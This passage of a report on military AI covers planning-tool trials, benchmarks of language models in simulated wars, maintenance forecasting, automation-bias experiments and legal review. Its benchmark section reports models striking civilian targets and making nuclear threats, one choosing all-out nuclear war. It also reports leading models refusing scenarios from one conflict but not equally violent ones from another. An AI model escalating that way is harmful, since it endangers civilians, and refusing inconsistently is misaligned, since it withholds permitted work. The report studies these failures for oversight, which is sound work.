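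Planning tools can also offer options that look sound but aren't. In a US Air Force trial called DASH-2, an algorithm took 10 seconds to produce a plan that took a human 16 minutes, but some plans were unworkable. One included infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The Air Force's own account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, says the software was as accurate as humans and that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

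The next trial, DASH-3, went much better. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the best tool's plans were 97% viable, against 48% for plans that people made in about 19 minutes, and that the team saw no invented facts. These figures compare the best tool with typical human performance, and they come from the service that ran the trial. They are still good evidence that well-built tools can beat a hurried human staff on problems of this kind, but weaker evidence about an analyst who asks a general chatbot an open question.

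A language model may also give different answers to the same question, and a planner will probably see only one of them. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which deals with security planning and not military command, bases a test on this inconsistency. The test asks the model for several actions and a prediction of how long the task would take after each. It treats widely differing predictions as a warning sign, but would miss an error that the model makes every time.

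### A benchmark of legal risk and regional bias

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured what OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose to attack in simulated wars. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30, and another model summarised the results for the next turn. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power plant, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran each model 10 times in each of three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90 simulations.

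Each civilian or dual-use target had an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. A bridge counted as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. A model that struck one of each would average (5 + 30 + 210) ÷ 3, or about 82 casualties per strike.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
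| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked purely civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of such strikes. The models hardly differed in strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need a careful judgement of proportionality. Expected casualties per strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A staff that consults a model repeatedly through a long crisis may therefore get harsher advice than a short test would suggest.

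Drinkall found little regional bias. The region in which a scenario was set made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets. But Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With 10 runs per setting, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

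The numbers are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would do in a war. Half the actions on the menu are strikes, which may encourage striking. Six countries each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes are about one choice in 70. The casualty values don't account for warnings, the time of day or how crowded a place is. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison and tested public models, not versions adapted for military use.

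### Tests of newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models graded each plan against checklists written by military-law experts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop, as a unit without a network connection might need, complied at 31% to 38.5%. Compressing them to run faster cut that to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

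Most violations occurred because models failed to notice that a legal limit applied. Asking them to reason before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Conflicting intelligence lowered decision quality more than missing intelligence did. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the other, so a commander who reads only the resulting plan would not know that the reports conflicted.

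The three leading commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. A planning staff that relies on such a model could therefore be unable to use it in one theatre but not another, for reasons unrelated to the law.

All three grading models were also among the nine tested, which is a weakness. However, their verdicts matched human experts' verdicts in 85% to 93% of a 27-scenario sample. The higher scores don't show that models have improved since Drinkall's study, because the tasks are too different.

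A third test, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), put GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini through simulated nuclear crises. All three made nuclear threats, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because random accidents in the simulation made its action more severe than the one it had chosen. An army's choice of supplier therefore affects how likely its system is to escalate, even if the buyers haven't measured this.

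### Forecasts of parts and fuel

A maintenance forecast can miss a worn part. It can also flag good parts as worn, which leads technicians to waste spares and ground aircraft that troops may need for a rescue. Underestimating fuel needs strands vehicles, while overestimating them sends out unnecessary convoys that may be attacked. The US Army Environmental Policy Institute estimated in 2009 that American forces in Afghanistan had about one person killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys in 2007.

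There is little public information about such errors, and there seems to be no published case in which investigators traced a military death to a wrong AI forecast of parts, fuel or maintenance. Trials add little evidence. Breaking Defense reported that the first of the Air Force's DASH exercises included refuelling friendly aircraft among its problems, and that officials said the machines made errors at about the same rate as people. The absence of cases may mean that the tools are safe or not yet widely used, or that nobody has checked the forecast after an accident.

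The closest documented example involves ordinary software rather than AI: the system that tracks parts for the F-35 fighter. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the system's electronic records were often wrong or missing. As a result, the system signalled that aircraft should stay on the ground when maintenance crews knew they were safe. Squadron leaders sometimes flew them anyway and accepted the risk themselves. If one of those aircraft had crashed, the officer who overruled the system would have looked reckless, even though squadrons had learned to ignore its warnings because its records were unreliable.

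After a serious aircraft accident, the US armed forces usually hold two inquiries. A safety investigation looks for the cause, and witnesses can speak in confidence because commanders may not use their statements to punish anyone. A separate legal investigation collects evidence for discipline and claims. Such inquiries can reconstruct events in great detail. After the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, investigators traced the confusion almost minute by minute, including a radio call of "Stop shooting at us". AI had no reported role in the incident. The Navy removed the ship's captain but would not say what other action it had taken, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

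A bad forecast is harder to identify, because a part rated at a 2% chance of failing will sometimes fail even if the rating was right. As with target scores, auditors would have to compare many ratings with what happened. If 100 out of 1,000 such parts failed, instead of the expected 20 or so, whoever kept using the model without checking it should explain why. Auditors can make this comparison only if the force has kept the forecasts, the model version and the sensor readings.

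### How the three compare

The reviewers for logistics errors are the best established, but almost no cases are known. Surveillance errors have identifiable victims, who often cannot get a hearing. A planning error may harm no one until someone carries out the plan, so planning errors depend most on headquarters staff to report them.

| | Surveillance | Command planning | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
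| Visibility of the error | The person detained knows that something is wrong but rarely knows the cause | Staff can see it if they check the sources; outsiders usually need a leak | Technicians can see a failed part, but a bad forecast shows up only across many parts |
| Delay before harm | Minutes at a checkpoint, or years on a watchlist | Hours in a crisis, or months for a standing plan | Usually weeks or months |
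| Body that could review it | A court or detention review board, if secrecy rules allow | An inspector general or a legislative committee | Accident investigators and public auditors |

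## Human approval and how reliance on AI is tested

Armed forces usually respond to concerns about AI errors by saying that a person approves every strike. That person can catch an outdated record, a false match or an invented report before anyone is killed, but only if working conditions allow it. In June 2026 more than 200 civil society groups and advocates warned that a "human in the loop" could become a means of "rubber-stamping" killing at speed, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

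A person "in the loop" must authorise each attack. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that will fire unless they veto it, often within a time limit. When people are "off the loop", the system finds and attacks targets by itself. Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", because rules that require one tend not to account for what people need and how working with a machine changes their behaviour.

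### What a reviewer needs

Human approval is more than a formality only if the reviewer could have reached a different answer and acted on it. To do that, the reviewer needs independent evidence, time, competence and the authority to refuse without penalty. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* has a similar list: training, time, authority and institutional support.

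Independent evidence is evidence that did not come through the system under review. In the earlier example of the bakery listed as a weapons store, a reviewer who sees only the software's summary can check whether the summary makes sense, but not whether the building contains weapons. To check that, they need the original footage, its date, and a source the software did not use, such as a call to someone who knows the street.

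The 20 seconds reportedly spent on each name from Lavender would not be enough for all this, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that report was probably wrong.

A competent reviewer understands both the target and the AI system. An imagery analyst with ten years' experience may recognise a rocket launcher at a glance but not know that the model was trained on desert images or what its score means.

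A reviewer has authority to refuse if a "no" stops the strike rather than just adding a comment to the file. What happens when the reviewer runs out of time also matters. If the strike goes ahead by default, an overworked reviewer approves it by doing nothing. If it lapses, the missed review causes delay rather than deaths, at least among people near the target.

Removing the penalty for refusing is probably the hardest part, because wrongly blocking an attack is more likely to harm a reviewer's career than wrongly approving one. If a reviewer blocks an attack on a real launcher and the launcher fires the next day, the whole headquarters will know who blocked it, whereas a mistaken approval of an attack on a farmer's lorry may never come to light. A unit that counts approvals per shift adds to the pressure to approve.

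Even a reviewer with all five advantages enters the process after other people have chosen the data, the threshold and the screen layout. Bode describes a "life-cycle" approach to human control, which also covers the people who develop, test, evaluate and retire a system.

### Meaningful human control and its rival

Meaningful human control is human involvement that is informed and effective enough for a person to answer for the outcome. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known philosophical account of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), where they proposed two conditions.

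The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reason for attacking a warehouse is that it holds weapons, the system should stop recommending the attack once the weapons are gone. It should also change its recommendation if families move in next door, when their presence is a reason not to attack. Software that responds only to lorry movements fails this condition even when its recommendation is correct.

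The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A colonel who signs a target list without knowing what the scores mean does not meet the condition, nor does an engineer who understands the scores but never knew that anyone would use them to choose people to kill.

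Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An automatic gun might satisfy both if it fires only at incoming missiles and an officer who knows its limits has checked the waters for other traffic. Approval by a reviewer who clears 60 targets an hour might not satisfy either condition. The account's weakness is that it gives no measurements, so honest people can disagree about whether a given headquarters meets the conditions.

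Some military researchers want to replace the idea of meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages it closely, and that the human role moves from control to command as machines do more. They base this on mission command, a philosophy with Prussian origins that NATO has adopted, in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. For example, an officer might order a group of drones to search a valley until dusk and report any vehicles, without flying over the village. The officer would then be accountable for the result, even without having approved each turn.

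The proposal fits how Western armies say they work, and it accounts for the fact that one person cannot steer 50 drones. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has also moved from the term "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

But mission command rests on mutual trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant can see that an order no longer serves its purpose, ask about it, and face a court martial for carrying it out badly. Software cannot be court-martialled, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles. A commander would therefore need better evidence about a machine than about a lieutenant before giving it the same freedom, especially about how it behaves when events depart from the plan. Mission command moves human judgement from each strike to the decision to delegate, so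 it is less useful for decision-support systems, where a person is still supposed to judge each target.

### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

Take a day like the first of the Iran war, with 1,000 targets, and suppose that a proper review takes one analyst three hours. Then:

people working at every hour = (targets per day × hours per review) ÷ 24

At three analyst-hours per target, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 3,000 analyst-hours. The headquarters would need 375 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, with 125 working at any time. If 20 people, the size of the Maven team in the earlier exercises, each worked eight hours to review the same number, they would have less than 10 minutes per target.

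The three hours per target are an assumption. An isolated radar might take minutes to review, and a man in a block of flats might take days. Planners prepare many of the targets for the first day of a war well in advance, and ten people working 40-hour weeks could get through 3,000 hours of review in seven and a half weeks. Reviews done that early go out of date, so someone has to look again shortly before launch. A 15-minute recheck of all 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or between 10 and 11 people working around the clock for a day. An army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can surely spare that many people.

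Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors find 30 and miss 20. If they are rushed and catch only 20%, they find 10 and miss 40. The commander who sets the pace and the number of reviewers has caused 20 more wrong strikes without making a mistake about any particular target.

A catch rate means little, however, without knowing how many good targets the reviewers rejected. A reviewer who rejected one target in five at random would catch about 10 of the 50 errors, but would also reject about 190 of the 950 good targets. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 60% of the errors, independently of the first, would leave only 8 of the 50 undetected.

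Armed forces do not seem to publish how often their reviewers catch AI errors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate is closer to 60% or 20%.

### Measures of reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Each decision falls into one of four boxes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts it | Correct use | Over-reliance, often due to automation bias |
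| The reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance, often due to "algorithm aversion" | Correct rejection |

Two rates follow from the table:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong targets have an over-reliance rate of 40%. Automation bias can also make people overlook what the system leaves out. An analyst who bombs a dairy because the software labelled it a fuel depot makes an error of commission. Never looking for a school because the software did not mark one on the map is an error of omission, and it will not appear in a log of accepted and rejected advice.

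Under-reliance can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. In 2003, Patriot battery crews made the opposite mistake of relying too much on their system.

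A reviewer who accepts an AI's advice was not necessarily influenced by it, because they might have reached the same conclusion alone. Experimenters therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, then let them change it. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is the clearest sign of automation bias.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters for people's trust in a machine as well as for the machine's confidence scores. A crew that relies on a model equally in the desert, where the model works well, and in a forest, where it does not, is poorly calibrated even if the crew's average trust is about right.

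Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect, but it is easy to misread. A very short time shows that the reviewer could not have checked carefully, but a long time does not show that they did, because a file can stay open while they deal with something else. How the times vary between cases is more informative. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on both a tank in open desert and a man in a block of flats is probably not checking either properly.

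The best test of over-reliance is to add targets known to be wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of guns and knives to X-ray images of real luggage. Because the wrong targets are known in advance, the share that reviewers approve gives the over-reliance rate directly, and nobody has to investigate in a war zone whether each target was correct.

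If a planted error is a fake target, the software must block it at the end of the review so that it never reaches a pilot, and planting it in an exercise is safer than in live operations. Planted errors also need to be about as rare and as plausible as real ones, since people who expect one target in five to be wrong will look harder than people who meet one in 500. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a better system may therefore need more testing, because they get so little practice in catching its errors. The test also needs enough planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still, at 95% confidence, be missing as many as 14% of such errors.

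### Low override rates and clean samples

Officials who want to show that a system works may point out that reviewers seldom overrule it. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, proves nothing alone. Here are two hypothetical units that each reject 2%:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
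| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 196 |

The rate at which reviewers override an AI system does not show how well they catch its errors. A unit with a good system and excellent reviewers might reject one recommendation in 50, and so might a unit with a bad system whose reviewers reject recommendations more or less at random. A high rate could come from careful reviewers with a poor system or from stubborn ones with a good system. To tell these cases apart, someone has to take a sample of the accepted targets and find out what was really there.

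A clean sample proves less than most people expect. Suppose that auditors check 300 randomly chosen targets and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. They can't say that it is zero. A handy approximation for any clean sample is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks

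They would need about 3,000 checks that find no errors to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Even 1% is a lot in a large campaign, since it would be 135 of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error they meet. If they notice only 60% of errors, 300 clean checks limit the true error rate to about 1.7%, and if they notice only 20%, to about 5%. The lower detection rate is likely when an auditor rereads the same file that misled the reviewer. The sample must also be random, not drawn from the cases with the best paperwork. The result applies only to the model, region and threshold that produced it, so the auditors should start counting again after a major software update.

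### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on reliance in a military task. The participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer, except in control rounds, which had no advice. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

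People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The explanation is plausible, but few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

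The three percentages include every switch, even switches to correct advice, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people. The participants also did hardly better than guessing in practice, getting 2.65 out of 5 right on average. For someone who is guessing, following an adviser described as well tested is not obviously a bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested reliance on uninformative advice, with more vivid stakes. The participants, students and online volunteers, first saw pictures of civilians and of the damage done by drone strikes. They then saw eight aerial images, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random.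 When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. The robot's advice lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

These results look much worse than those of Horowitz and Kahn partly because the studies counted different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the machine disagreed with the participant. Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice, and random advice agrees with a participant's first answer about half the time. Their participants switched in 23% of all rounds with human or AI advice, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

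The rest of the difference may be due to the evidence available to participants. Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked image again, so they had only a fading memory to compare with the machine's confident output. A reviewer who sees a recommendation without the footage behind it is in roughly the same position. This gives some support to the view that independent evidence is what a reviewer needs most, although neither experiment tested that directly.

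### Cadets and officers

Neither experiment tells us much about people who do this work for a living. Kahn and colleagues came closer in May 2025, when they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and at cases in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI, they estimated how often each group switched to the wrong answer:

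| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched when told the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The same paper gives lower figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians. These are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. An army could truthfully quote the lower figure to make its staff look good.

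The gap between the groups is large and encouraging, but its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may have helped, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage. They had passed a selective admission process, they were all at an American academy while the civilians came from nine countries, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. A trial that randomly assigned cadets to receive training or not would be a much better test of whether training caused the difference.

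The cadets paid attention to what the experimenters told them about testing, and the civilians hardly did. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment advice from the "extensively tested" adviser was no less likely to be wrong. It is sensible for trained people to rely more on a system they are told is well tested, but doing so leaves them dependent on the accuracy of that description. If a supplier or a headquarters exaggerates the testing, it may mislead the best-trained reviewers most.

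The finding on "algorithm aversion" is also weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed it in about 45% of rounds, far more often than automation bias, and conclude that training does not seem to stop people from ignoring good advice. The 45% appears to include cadets who were right from the start, received advice that agreed with them and had no reason to change their answer. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with such advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out the rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. How often cadets reject good advice therefore remains unknown.

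Most other research on soldiers records their opinions rather than their behavior. The US Army officer Paul Lushenko has surveyed cadets with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, and has run a conjoint experiment in the US military, published in 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, which shows which features raise or lower trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this work that some military respondents trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

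That is useful to anyone planning to introduce a new system, but it doesn't show what the same officers would do when they were tired and had many targets left to review. The West Point cadets were more inclined than the civilians to doubt that AI is more accurate than people, and they followed wrong advice less often. In the combined sample, though, a person's attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice, so a commander could not use a questionnaire about attitudes to identify the reviewers least likely to do so.

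Public opinion surveys also measure stated attitudes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. The sample was different from Horowitz and Kahn's, and the countries only partly overlapped. The survey covered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, with varying amounts of human control. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The public evidently wants a human to decide. The survey did not cover whether respondents would still be satisfied if that human had only 10 minutes to decide and no footage.

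Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They want others to repeat it with sergeants, mid-career officers and the other services. Their cadets were about 22 years old, had no lives at stake and looked at drawings of aircraft for a few seconds. A trained crew knows its equipment far better, and works while tired, under orders and as a team. Bode notes that automation bias gets worse under pressure and stress. An experiment still missing would test serving crews on the system they use, late in a long shift, with planted errors. Armies may have done this and kept the results secret.

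### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses at a US congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

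In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (June 2026), Human Rights Watch called on states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules and guarantees to deal with the dangers.

Proponents usually reply that well-designed AI support improves human judgement. Marijan, who is sceptical, summarises their argument that the tools may give commanders a better picture of the situation, reduce their mental load and let them react faster. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as changing how people divide up their work, which could, "in a perfect world", let them spend their time better.

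The reply has merit because a reviewer without AI would often be hurried too. Nobody can read 179 data sources in three hours, let alone in ten minutes. Software can also look for reasons not to strike. It could warn that the newest image of a building is four years old, that two reports come from the same informant, or that a playground has appeared next door. A system used this way also makes errors, but a false alarm causes delay and does not usually lead to deaths.

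Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A better design might hide the machine's score until the analyst has recorded a view, show each source's date beside it, and require the analyst to open the original footage before approving. Each of these steps slows the process, and speed is the main benefit promised to buyers of such systems.

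Marijan objects that AI also shapes the decision before the reviewer sees it, by affecting which information comes first, which options look credible and how much time is left. A good interface at the last step would not fix that. Kahn and colleagues add that a unit can over-rely on a system even if its staff are unbiased, when they follow standard procedures that place more trust in the system than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who approved the procedures.

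An army could test the proponents' claim fairly cheaply by giving the same targets, some of them wrong, to analysts alone, to the AI alone and to analysts using the AI, all under the same deadline. The claim would hold if analysts using the AI caught more of the wrong targets than either did alone, without rejecting more of the correct ones. The experiments so far have not made this comparison for targeting. They gave people advice that was right or wrong at random, so they show how people respond to bad advice but not whether trained analysts and a good system do better together.

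## Duties before use: legal review, testing and named officers

Law and policy can assign duties to the people who choose, test and field a system, so that investigators know whom to question when a strike goes wrong. The main duties are to review the system's legality, test it, name a responsible officer and keep records. Most of these duties exist only in militaries' internal policies, and some do not cover decision-support systems.

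### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews, according to a 2019 count cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States and Israel, which have not joined, also review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law.

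If an army bound by the protocol wants to buy software that ranks buildings as possible targets, its duty to review the software begins as soon as it studies it, although an early review can be light. The army can't rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review, because the seller may exaggerate the software's accuracy and the army may combine it with weapons that nobody else considered.

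The reviewers must then decide whether the software is a weapon, means or method of warfare, terms the protocol does not define. Lawyers usually describe a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that, on this definition, Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" all need review even though people make the final decisions, while software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The ICRC also favours reviewing software that influences how forces use their weapons, but calls it a method of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025 that states and experts had not yet addressed the question systematically. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a platform such as Maven could fall outside its reviews.

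The case for including targeting software in legal reviews is strong. A ranked list of buildings to bomb affects an attack at least as much as a gunsight does, and a narrow reading of the duty to review would let an army avoid it by moving the same function to a headquarters server. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recommends that reviewers focus less on a system's label and more on what it does, identify the rules that govern that function, and check whether the army could follow those rules when using the system.

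Once reviewers accept a case, they check whether any treaties ban or restrict the specific technology, then apply general rules such as distinction. They must consider all the state's international obligations, so software that relies on mass phone surveillance may raise privacy questions. They assess normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. For decision-support software, expected use should include tired officers accepting wrong advice, because this is predictable.

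Reviewers can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in other conditions. Reviewers could list those limits in a checklist for commanders and write them into the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. For the building-ranking software, they might set a minimum score and confine its use to the region where the army tested it.

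AI makes these judgements harder. Reviewers can't tell from good test results why a model gave the right answers, and its success may depend on conditions that later change. Suppliers often hold the performance data, and according to the Lieber Institute article, contracts and trade secrets can keep it from the reviewers. Buchan argues that reviewers may have to heavily restrict or reject a system if technical experts can't show that it is predictable and secure. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell how often systems are restricted or rejected for this reason.

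### When a model changes

Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, means and methods, but suppliers may update a model every few weeks. In Buchan's view, only a material change requires another review. For example, altering software that defends an army's own network so that it can attack the enemy's would require one, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's 2024 guide goes further for autonomous weapons and extends legal review throughout their time in service. Maven's move from analysing video to targeting would probably count as a material change under either approach.

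Retraining is harder to classify, because the purpose stays the same while the errors change. Suppose a new version finds 92% of rocket launchers instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 8% of other vehicles instead of 5%. The supplier could truthfully advertise better detection, and a lawyer who read only a description of the update would not notice that wrong flags had risen by 60%. An army could rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and reopen the legal review whenever a result falls outside limits the reviewers set in advance. This would catch the change without requiring a full review every month.

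### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Their design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, train the operators and complete a legal review.

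Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This list is more practical than a general test of material change because under it, moving a weapon from desert to forest can require a new review even if the code stays the same.

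The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", which leaves out most decision-support software. Software that points out possible targets to an operator, or ranks the targets already selected, may be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If it is part of a missile launcher, the directive's rules on testing and training apply to it. Oddly, they do not apply if the same software runs on a separate platform at headquarters.

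In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame the gap on a flawed assumption that these systems preserve human judgement because they only influence the use of force. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, make legal review mandatory and name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that relies on AI-generated targets.

### The January 2026 strategy and the rewrite

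US policy has since put more weight on speed. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race. Its central judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and calls for contracts that let the department put AI to "any lawful use".

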